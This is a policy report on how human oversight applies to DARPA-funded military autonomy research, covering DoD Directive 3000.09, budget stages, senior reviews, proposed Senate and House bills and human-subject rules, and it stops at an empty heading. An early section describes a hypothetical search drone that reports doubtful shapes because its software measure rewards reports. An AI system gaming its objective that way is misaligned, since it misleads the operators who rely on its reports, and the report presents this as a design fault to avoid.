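# Human oversight requirements in defence-funded autonomy research and how DARPA's broad agency announcements structure them

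## Who funds and carries out military autonomy research

Military autonomy research studies and builds aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and software that can carry out a task for an armed force without a person steering each step. Human oversight is how people authorise, watch, correct and stop these systems. The best-known US sponsor of the research is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a small Department of Defense agency that pays outside organisations to attempt high-risk work. Since 2025 the government has used the name Department of War for the department, including in its budget papers. Most oversight rules predate the change, so this report uses "Department of Defense" throughout.

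### DARPA, its programme managers and its performers

The US Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the first Soviet Sputnik satellite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA runs no laboratories. It had a little over 200 government employees in 2021, about 100 of them programme managers, and spent its budget mainly through contracts. In fiscal year 2020, industry performed 62% of its research, universities 18%, and government laboratories and other in-house bodies 11%. Other non-profit organisations, federally funded research centres and foreign entities performed the rest. DARPA calls any organisation that carries out the funded work a "performer", whether it is a large arms manufacturer or a university group with no experience of weapons.

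Programme managers hold most of the influence over what performers do. DARPA's *Program Managers* describes them as the people who conceive, plan and oversee the research and set its challenges and milestones. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with programme managers at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of civilian basic science, who generally inherit existing programmes and must rely on panels of outside scientists to rank proposals. A DARPA programme manager invents the programme, can choose whether to use peer review, and in effect selects and ends projects. The director of the technical office and the director of DARPA must agree to each of these decisions, but the programme manager's authority is still unusual for a federal agency. Programme managers generally stay three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave every year.

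This arrangement affects oversight because progress towards the milestones determines whether a project keeps its money. A milestone for how quickly a person can halt a machine gives every performer a reason to work on that, whereas work on the stop function earns no credit if the milestones cover only speed and range. Some checks come before the milestones. Every programme begins with answers to eight questions, known as the Heilmeier Catechism, which test whether the risk is worth taking. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* also describes a visiting scholar who helps programme managers and performers consider the ethical, legal and societal implications of their work, though this advice depends on a programme manager who wants to use it.

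DARPA is also separate from the army, navy and air force. It can fund ideas that address no formal military requirement, which is the detailed statement of capabilities and specifications that a weapon must meet before a service acquires it. This freedom accounts for much of the agency's reputation for invention. It also means that a project may start before anyone has settled who will use the result, and therefore who will supervise it.

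### A drone that searches

A small surveillance drone told to search a valley for an hour and report any vehicles could plan its own route, whereas a simpler automatic drone would fly between preset waypoints and leave people to review the pictures. The first drone's software divides the valley into cells and estimates how likely each one is to contain a vehicle. The drone flies to where the next look should be most informative, and the software then updates its estimates. If the estimate for a cell is 30% and the camera detects four out of five vehicles present, one pass with nothing seen lowers the estimate to about 8%, and the drone will probably go elsewhere. If the camera picks up a shape like a truck, the software has to choose between circling for a better view and sending a report at once, taking into account the battery needed to get home.

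Autonomy is the capacity to select actions without a person selecting each one. It comes in degrees and applies to particular functions. A drone might be completely free to choose its route within a valley but not to decide whether to leave it.

A goal-directed agent is a system that receives an objective and chooses its own actions to reach it. The search drone is one. Its designers must turn the ordinary-language instruction "search and report" into something the software can pursue, such as the number of vehicles reported per hour. A drone built to raise that number will also report doubtful shapes, because the measure doesn't penalize false reports. The people who gave the instruction would call this a mistake, even though the drone is doing well by the software's measure.

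The operator is the person who runs or supervises the drone while it is working. The programme manager decides what the project should achieve, and the performer's engineers write the software, but none of them has to be at the console when the drone flies over a real valley. During research, the operator may well be one of those engineers, who knows why the drone turned away from the road. A soldier who sees only the turn, and not the 30% or the 8%, is much less able to judge it.

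A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's consent before it acts. For example, a drone that finds a truck requests permission to descend for a closer look and stays where it is until the operator agrees. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes, so the drone notifies the operator that it is about to descend and then does so unless the operator calls it off. If the operator is busy or the radio link fails, only the drone with a human on the loop will descend.

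The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to individual decisions rather than to a whole machine. The same drone can have a human on the loop for its route and in the loop for crossing the edge of the valley. Neither term guarantees much about the quality of the supervision, since an operator who approves forty requests in ten minutes is still in the loop for all forty.

### From research to fielding

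The Department of Defense divides its research and development money into numbered budget activities, which indicate fairly exactly how far a project is from a weapon in service. *Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation Appropriations* (2022), a chapter of the department's financial regulations, defines these activities. The defence procurement rules, in *235.001 Definitions*, use the same definitions to set what "research and development" means. The table applies the first five categories to the search drone. Its last column gives the money that the department requested for DARPA in April 2026, for the fiscal year that began on 1 October, as listed in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

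| Budget activity | Purpose of the money | The search drone at this stage | DARPA request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Knowledge, with no specific application in mind | The mathematics of searching with an unreliable sensor | $388 million |
| 6.2 Applied research | Ways to meet a recognised need, short of developing a system | Search software in simulation and on a laboratory aircraft | $2,099 million |
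| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests | A prototype drone searching a training range | $2,439 million |
| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes tried in a realistic operating environment | A nearly complete drone flying with a military unit | None |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | Engineering of an approved system before full-rate production | The model that a service intends to buy | None |

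A further $113 million for DARPA is for management support (category 6.6), such as salaries and offices. Category 6.7 pays for upgrades to systems already in the field or cleared for production, so new search software for a drone in service would probably fall there. Fielding, when forces receive and use the drone, comes after all the research categories.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) places the main division in the Defense Department's research budget after category 6.3. The department calls categories 6.1 to 6.3 its "science and technology" budget, which builds knowledge for future systems. Categories 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7 fund work that applies existing knowledge to current or near-term operational needs. All of DARPA's research money is in the first three categories.

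In practice, the numbered categories do not cleanly separate research from acquisition, the process by which the Department of Defense develops and buys equipment. This is mostly because of 6.3, which is also DARPA's largest category. The department's regulation describes the product of 6.3 work as proof that a technology is feasible, "rather than the development of hardware for service use", yet the same definition gives 6.3 projects the goal of moving into acquisition. DARPA's calls for proposals also connect the two. *Redefining Possible* (2021), from the Tactical Technology Office, which works on vehicles and aircraft, sought demonstrations "in realistic, operationally relevant conditions". It also allowed a company that completed a prototype under an "other transaction", a form of award outside most federal contracting rules, to receive a production contract if the original agreement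 provided for one. Research can therefore include a prototype searching a training range with soldiers below and a military operator at the console.

The department requested about $5.0 billion for DARPA, which is under 2% of the $344 billion it sought for research, development, test and evaluation, but about 19% of the science and technology part. The services also pay for autonomy research, although their budget lines change. In fiscal year 2026 the army had three lines dedicated to artificial intelligence and machine learning, one in each science and technology category, worth about $68 million together. The 2027 request contains no money for any of them. The work may still continue, since a service can pay for it under a line for vehicles or aircraft.

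The largest sum in the request with autonomy in its title is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the budget lists under the Secretary's own office and places in category 6.4, the much later prototype stage. The group had $226 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the department asked for $54.6 billion, nearly eleven times the request for all of DARPA. The group may not receive that much, because this is only a request and $53.6 billion of it is "mandatory" money, which lies outside the ordinary annual appropriations. Even a fraction of the $54.6 billion would give the prototype stage far more money than the research stage that feeds it. Design choices made in a 6.2 project, including what an operator can see and stop, could then reach military units before anyone has much time to revisit them.

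### The gap between the rule and the research

The best-known US rule on human judgment over the use of force, DoD Directive 3000.09, covers weapon systems. Search software is not a weapon system, and at the basic research stage (6.1) there may not even be a drone. DARPA often finds its performers through broad agency announcements, which are public calls that state a problem and let proposers choose their own approach. In its guide to these calls, DARPA (2023) limits them to basic and applied research and to development that is not tied to a specific system. The directive therefore does not apply to much autonomy research when the performer starts work.

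There is some reason not to apply rules on the use of force to a search algorithm until somebody proposes to use force, especially in 6.1 work at universities, since the same algorithm can find lost hikers as well as trucks. That reason is weaker for the projects that DARPA's offices ask for by name. The Tactical Technology Office call asked for greater autonomy in single aircraft and in groups of them, partly to increase "overall effectiveness and lethality", and for ground combat robots that could keep up with human fighters. For space, it asked for artificial intelligence that would evaluate satellite data and help to create "kill chains", the sequences of steps that lead from finding a target to attacking it. The search drone could supply the first step of such a chain with almost no change to its code. If its reports went to a gun battery instead of an intelligence officer, the tendency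 to report doubtful shapes, which the designers built in during research, would become a much more serious fault.

Oversight can begin before a project produces a weapon. In 2003 Congress restricted the use of funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to find terrorists by mining a very large database. According to the Congressional Research Service, the objections concerned privacy and the abuse of government authority, and the restriction came through an appropriations act. But Congress seldom intervenes in a single programme, and it did so here only after a public dispute. For an ordinary project, the obligations have to come from general rules on research, the text of the announcement, or the terms of the award. The rest of this report depends on whether any of these requires the search drone's designers to give an operator the means to understand and stop it, and at what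 stage.

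## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

If someone fitted the search drone with a warhead, DoD Directive 3000.09 would apply to it. The U.S. Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define that phrase, ban any kind of weapon outright, or require a person to approve each attack. Readers have to work out what the phrase requires from the rest of the document, which sorts weapons into categories, sets duties for their design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve some of them.

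### How the directive classifies weapons

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which select their own targets but let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

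An armed search drone could fall into any of these categories with little change to its hardware. Suppose it finds four trucks, ranks them and shows the list to a soldier, who marks one. The drone then follows that truck, picks the moment to dive and steers itself in. This is a semi-autonomous weapon because, under the definition, software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which target to attack. If the drone chooses the truck itself while the soldier watches with a stop button, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If no soldier is supervising, it is an unsupervised autonomous weapon.

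An operator may select a group instead of a single object, but the group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of one model, does not qualify. The directive has no comparable guidance on how large an "individual target" may be, which can affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators had directed the drone towards the station, and its software then picked a specific object, probably the propane tanks. If the station was the target, the software only chose an aiming point. If the station contained several possible targets, the software selected one of them, and the drone was an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

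The directive doesn't use the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop", but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly matches them to the directive's categories.

| Category | What a person does | Nearest loop term | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or the specific group | In the loop | Not needed, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
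| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, watches, and can end an attack | On the loop | Needed, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon within limits set beforehand | Out of the loop | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The terms match only loosely. The directive can class a homing missile as semi-autonomous for its whole flight because the pilot selected the target aircraft before launch, even though the pilot may have no way to call the missile back. "In the loop" suggests a person who is still involved when the weapon strikes. The standard of human judgment also applies to every row of the table, so putting a person in the loop does not by itself satisfy it.

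### What designers have to build

The most concrete duty is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and any other relevant constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander authorises the armed drone to attack vehicles in the valley until three o'clock. At two minutes to three it is chasing a truck towards the ridge, and its software estimates that it will catch the truck beyond the valley's edge, so it must break off or request operator input. To do this, it must estimate where and when the attack will finish as well as track its present position, because a drone that checked only its present position would detect the problem too late.

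The directive requires that a trained operator can readily understand the screen, including which actions fall to the person and which the system will perform. The screen must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. A soldier who saw the armed drone turn and did not know why would have a fair complaint under these provisions. But the directive does not specify how much of the system's reasoning the screen should show. An engineer could argue that the 30% and 8% figures belong in a log for auditors because they would only distract an operator with seconds to decide.

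Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so it does not require reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The search drone tends to report doubtful shapes, so someone would have to decide how many of them it may attack per hundred real trucks. The directive gives no number, but it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

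No separate rule covers a lost radio link. "Communications degradation" appears only in the glossary, as one possible cause of failure, so designers have to infer the required behaviour from other provisions. A semi-autonomous drone may continue towards a truck that its operator has already selected, but it may not select another. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, came close to this arrangement. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and strike even after losing the signal.

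An operator-supervised drone is harder to design. By definition, its operator must be able to end an attack even after a failure, including a broken radio link. The designers would need a way to stop the attack that doesn't depend on the radio, such as making the drone break off whenever it loses contact. Without one, the drone no longer fits the definition and loses any exemption from senior approval that depended on supervision. An unsupervised autonomous drone doesn't need the link, and it may keep attacking until it reaches its time or area limit if senior officials approved it on those terms.

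### Testing, and testing again after changes

Before the military fields a weapon, engineers must verify the hardware and software against their specifications and validate them against the intended use. Testers must then try the whole weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". If a drone learned to recognise trucks from photographs, for example, the adversary in a realistic test would use decoy trucks.

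The rules on later changes are more detailed, and they matter more for software that is updated often. Suppose the armed drone has four operating states: searching, tracking, awaiting consent and attacking. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which. An update meant to speed up tracking could accidentally let the drone go straight from tracking to attacking without the operator's consent, even though nobody had changed the operator's screen. The directive requires tests after every change to confirm that critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state then needs its own tests. Changes to the matrix "may require" operational testing of the entire weapon, at the discretion of the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

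Testers must also show that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but it also means engineers can quickly change the weapon's behaviour in other ways, so retesting has to be just as quick.

### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the same approval is needed again, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Formal development starts at Milestone B for the largest acquisition programmes and after the preliminary design review for others, so much design work happens before these officials have to review the weapon.

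At the first review, officials check the design and plans. They must confirm that the weapon has the capabilities that human judgment requires, that it can stay within limits of time and area, that its method of choosing targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, officials need demonstrations that the screens, training and doctrine work. There must also be a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures.

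A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation that analysed the directive in 2023, thought these revised rules might address critics' old complaint that early armed drones had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The search drone would also be deployed unarmed first and armed later.

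Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that select only equipment as targets while defending deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles;
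- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The base-defence exemption makes sense because an operator cannot approve each target when a gun must stop twenty incoming missiles in half a minute, and the missiles have nobody inside. Human Rights Watch itself accepted that such an exception may be legitimate. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser because it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. It could come to cover many engagements as the services field more of these vehicles. Exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing requirements, and the department's acquisition guidance must require a written record of why each one is exempt.

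In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver covers the approvals and the accompanying checks. As written, it doesn't lift the basic duty to design for human judgment, but it waives the reviews that would have confirmed that the designers had met that duty.

Almost nothing is public about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. The 2019 statement could mean that the department had no autonomous weapons outside the exemptions or that officials had interpreted the exemptions broadly, and an outsider cannot tell which.

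### Judgment and control

Many governments and campaigners prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control", under which people must control the choice of targets and the attack itself. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and to regulate the rest. In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that thought a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions was necessary. The United States opposed a new treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

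An attack can involve human judgment without human control. Suppose a commander studies the valley for two days, establishes that only enemy vehicles use its road, and launches unsupervised drones with a one-hour limit. The commander has exercised judgment, and the directive allows for judgment of this kind, since the first senior review considers the "envisioned planning and employment processes" for the weapon. It is less clear that the commander has control, because nobody can call the drones back if a school bus turns onto the road after forty minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm, so the commander would lack control by its definition.

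The other important difference is that meaningful human control, as these groups propose it, sets a minimum. Weapons that fall below it would be illegal, whatever the military need. The US standard sets no minimum, so a weapon with very little human involvement can still pass if officials think that little is appropriate. Just Security considers meaningful human control equally ambiguous, though, and "meaningful" does leave much the same room for argument as "appropriate".

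US officials have objected to the word "control" for years, and the 2023 revision removed it in several places. One deleted phrase referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told campaigners that the change was for technical accuracy and that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Deleting this phrase probably made little difference, since the current text still requires tests of whether outsiders can interfere with a weapon.

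### A formation that scatters

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

At launch, the swarm was semi-autonomous because a person had selected a particular formation of tanks, which is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. But a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so if the formation broke up soon after the sighting, its members could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres. Other tanks of the same model may also be in that circle. A drone that recognises tanks only by their shape cannot distinguish the ones the brigade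 selected from the others. In practice it would be attacking a type of target, which the directive expressly excludes from the definition of a specific group.

Just Security says this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear how to assign responsibility to the commander if the swarm then violated the laws of war. It asks the department to say how tightly bounded a target group must be. The directive partly answers this in its treatment of "fire and forget" missiles. These count as semi-autonomous if the procedures for using them maximise the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the ones a person selected. Whether the swarm passed the same test would depend on how far the tanks had spread and what else was nearby. It might pass if it arrived after two minutes, but probably not after twenty.

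The designers could have a reconnaissance drone keep every tank in sight and send the swarm their current positions, so that the original selection would still identify them. Without that, the drones could ask the operator to select again, or return. They could also hunt on their own, but then the brigade would be using an autonomous weapon, and the directive requires commanders to have specific approval before they use a weapon in that way. Whether three senior officials have to examine the swarm's design therefore depends on the unclear definition.

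### A drone that can attack alone

Just Security's second case concerns real products, the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by the defence company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another, and carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort once the drone has found a potential target. The drone could be an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one.

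The definitions overlap because one describes a capability and the other a purpose. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets but is intended to engage only those an operator has selected meets both definitions.

The semi-autonomous exemption from senior review covers only weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous ones. A weapon with both kinds of mode therefore needs approval unless another exemption covers it. If the military buys a drone with a setting that lets it attack on its own, and plans to use that setting, the drone needs a review even if operators consent to every strike in its first year. If the military has no plan to use the setting, the drone may well be exempt, but a commander who later wanted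 to switch the setting on would need specific approval first.

The weakness of this otherwise reasonable arrangement is that an order may be the only thing enforcing the requirement for consent. If the attack-alone function is a menu option, a unit under pressure can turn it on in seconds and the drone will still work. If turning it on requires new software, someone has to write and install it, and the change triggers the tests described above. The directive treats both drones alike as long as the intention is the same.

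### Whether "appropriate" can bind anyone

Critics of the directive often treat its central phrase as too vague to restrain anybody. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A design standard binds only if some weapon could fail it.
2. The directive does not fix what level of human judgment is appropriate for any given weapon.
3. The officials who decide this belong to the department that wants the weapon, and they don't publish their decisions.
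4. Therefore any weapon that those officials want will meet the standard.

Human Rights Watch supplies most of the support for the second and third steps. It objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it, and it asks for reviews that outsiders can see. It also points to weaker wording in the 2023 version, which uses the phrase "sufficient confidence" six times, whereas the 2012 version aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust.

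Some of Human Rights Watch's other complaints about the text are less convincing. It objected to the change from "shall" to "will" throughout the document, but this follows the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall". It also worried that a new definition of "unintended engagement" might leave out harm to civilians from attacks on legitimate targets, but the full definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

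The United States has replied that the vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US delegation told the United Nations in a 2016 statement that the right level of human judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. No single level would suit both a gun defending a base against twenty missiles and a drone looking for trucks near a village. The gun would be useless if a person had to approve each shot, but a rule loose enough for the gun would let the drone attack farmers.

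This answers the second step well, because standards that depend on context can bind people. Drivers, for example, have a legal duty to take reasonable care, though no statute lists what that means at every junction. The duty has force because independent judges apply it and publish their reasons, so later drivers and courts know roughly what it requires. The directive has no equivalent, so the US reply barely addresses the third step, which is the stronger part of the criticism.

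The conclusion is still too strong if it covers the whole directive. A weapon that nobody can deactivate, or that can't keep to a time limit, would fail the directive's requirements whatever anyone thinks is appropriate. These requirements bind designers, but they don't specify how much a person must know and decide before a particular attack, which is what "appropriate levels of human judgment" is supposed to govern.

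Recent evidence suggests that the department doesn't always follow through on its broad principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. Four of the ten officials reported that their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 "responsible AI" tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo, which has less authority than a directive. Still, Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring arrangements before the department fields any autonomous weapon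 that needs senior review, and a project whose managers don't know whether the system will be monitored is poorly prepared to meet that requirement.

### Changes since June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum on speeding up the military use of AI gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update the directive. By early December there was no public sign of a revised text, and the 2023 version remained the one to follow.

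Just Security hoped that the update would do more than clarify the definition of a target group. The directive regulates weapon systems, but software is increasingly used at an earlier stage, to combine intelligence reports, propose targets and draft plans of attack. If the unarmed search drone sent its reports to a separate planning program, and that program recommended trucks as targets to a gun battery, the program would influence the decision to attack more than anything in the gun. It is not clear how the directive would categorise such a program.

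The memorandum also exposes a weakness of directives, which an administration can rewrite without Congress. A statute would be harder to change, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed one in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the proposal would write the existing review process into law, keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

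The draft then requires that human operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its use of force. The weapon must also have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. Supervision would be the largest change, since the current directive lets senior officials approve weapons that nobody supervises. The records would let investigators who wanted to know why the armed drone chose a tractor check what the software had estimated. The current duty to make technology auditable doesn't specify what records anyone must keep. The committee also wanted a central store of data on failures and near misses.

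How strict these duties are depends on their qualifiers. The committee took much of its text from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the version of Kelly's bill published by the U.S. Congress, the duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". Read literally, the second qualifier would exempt a weapon from supervision if it was designed to work without it. If the committee's text kept that qualifier, the duties on supervision and intervention would again depend on what counts as "appropriate".

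The fail-safe duty also has a technical problem. Kelly's bill requires manual control when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed (fed false signals), but jamming disrupts the radio link a distant operator would use to take control. For a drone far from its operator, the practical fail-safe is to stop attacking and leave rather than switch to manual control.

The Coons and Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. The committee's draft would rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to confirm that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the department asked Congress that year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Its firmest rule would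 prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

A bipartisan group of three House members introduced a separate bill in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means oversight alone would be enough. A more demanding clause would require commanders, for the first five years, to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, which for the search drone might be a soldier with binoculars.

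None of this was law by the end of November. The Senate failed to take up its defence bill on 14 July, when a procedural vote went 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 eight days later (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The dispute in both chambers was mainly about the war in Iran and had little to do with autonomy. Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). If it doesn't finish before its term ends in January, the bill will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

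## Which oversight rules apply before there is a weapon

Suppose DARPA funds the search drone, and in the final year of research the performer fits it with a small warhead and has it destroy an empty truck on a test range. No military service has decided to buy the drone. Several rules will have applied by then, but most of them protect the people who take part in the tests or live near the range. They do not determine what the drone may later do to anyone else.

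| Step | Main rules | Whom they protect |
|---|---|---|
| The performer wins the award | The terms of the award, and AI principles that bind the department's staff | Depends on the terms |
| Engineers run the software in simulation | The same | Future users and people the system may affect, in general terms |
| Soldiers try the console in a study | Human-subject rules | The soldiers in the study |
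| The unarmed drone flies at a range | Range and flight safety approval | Range staff, other aircraft, people nearby |
| The armed drone attacks an empty truck | Safety approval again, and arguably the design and testing duties of Directive 3000.09 | People at the range, then future operators and people who are not targets |
| A service begins formal development | Senior review and a preliminary legal review, if the weapon needs senior approval | Everyone the law of war protects |

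### Whether the directive covers experiments

In January 2023 Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that Directive 3000.09 "does not, does not, cover S&T", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. S&T is science and technology, the part of the budget that includes all of DARPA's research money. By his account, the directive does not apply to the agency's projects, even field experiments. This exception was large in 2023, when even the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental.

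The directive itself contains no such exception. The U.S. Department of Defense applies it to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and to all defence agencies, including DARPA. The exclusions cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines and anything that is not a weapon system, but do not mention research or experiments. On a plain reading, the directive covers the version of the search drone with the warhead but not the unarmed one, whichever budget category funds the work.

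Horowitz's statement fits the senior reviews much better than the rest of the directive. The first review is required only before formal development, which starts at Milestone B, when engineering of a product for the forces begins. In smaller programmes, it starts after a preliminary design review has shown that the design can meet its requirements. The second review is required before "fielding", which the directive defines as putting a weapon into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A DARPA demonstration is neither formal development nor fielding, so the drone can hit its truck before any of the senior officials has reviewed the design.

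However, the duty to design for human judgment has no start date. The directors of the defence agencies must design and develop weapons that allow such judgment. They must also "consider for support only" those autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive's standards. Read literally, this would require DARPA's director to check an armed project against the directive before funding it. But the directive doesn't assign anyone outside the agency to confirm that this has happened, and a senior official responsible for the policy evidently didn't think it applied. Because nobody checks compliance until Milestone B, the duty will probably get most of its attention then.

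The definition of fielding covers operational use whatever route the weapon took to get there, and it explicitly includes prototyping efforts. If a military unit borrows the armed prototype for a real operation, the weapon counts as fielded, and the second review is due unless an exemption or waiver applies. The start of formal development is harder to identify in a fast prototyping project, because the project may have no design review that clearly matches the one in the definition.

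DARPA can also get advice early. The directive's 2023 revision created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, research, legal and testing offices and the Joint Staff. At the request of a defence agency's director, the group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems it would face there. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version it wasn't clear whom to talk to or how to start a review. Michael Klare, of the Arms Control Association, thought project managers could now proceed knowing which criteria they would have to satisfy. A DARPA programme manager could write those criteria into a project's milestones years before the review, though the directive doesn't require it.

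### Soldiers as research subjects

Human-subject rules apply much earlier and have more force. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2025), an open call for basic and applied research, requires proposers who expect to involve human subjects to follow the agency's approval procedures and supply the necessary information with the proposal.

The general rules behind these procedures are 32 CFR 219, which is the department's version of the regulation that most federal agencies share for research on people, and DoD Instruction 3216.02. Unless a study is exempt, an institutional review board, a committee that includes at least one non-scientist, must approve it before anyone takes part. A department official then reviews the board's decision. Participants must normally give informed consent, and a soldier's superiors may not influence the decision to volunteer.

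Suppose the performer wants to know how many drones one soldier can supervise. Twenty soldiers sit at simulated consoles with four drones, then eight, then sixteen, and the researchers record how many false trucks each soldier approves. The board would consider whether the sessions are exhausting, whether a poor score could reach a soldier's commander, and whether people can leave when they like. It would not consider whether one person ought to supervise sixteen armed drones, because the federal regulation says boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the research risks they weigh. If the soldiers approved half of the false trucks, that would be an alarming finding about the drone's design, but the performer could continue with the design without breaking any human-subject rule.

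These rules can also make research on oversight less attractive, because a project that studies the quality of supervision needs approvals that a project ignoring the question can avoid. A person generally becomes a human subject when a study collects information about that person. If a soldier launches a drone and the researchers measure only how well it searches, there may be no human subject and no need for a review board, but measuring the soldier's attention as well makes the soldier a human subject and brings in the board. That is a poor reason to weaken the protections, but a programme manager who wants evidence about supervisors has to schedule time for the approvals.

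### Permission to fly

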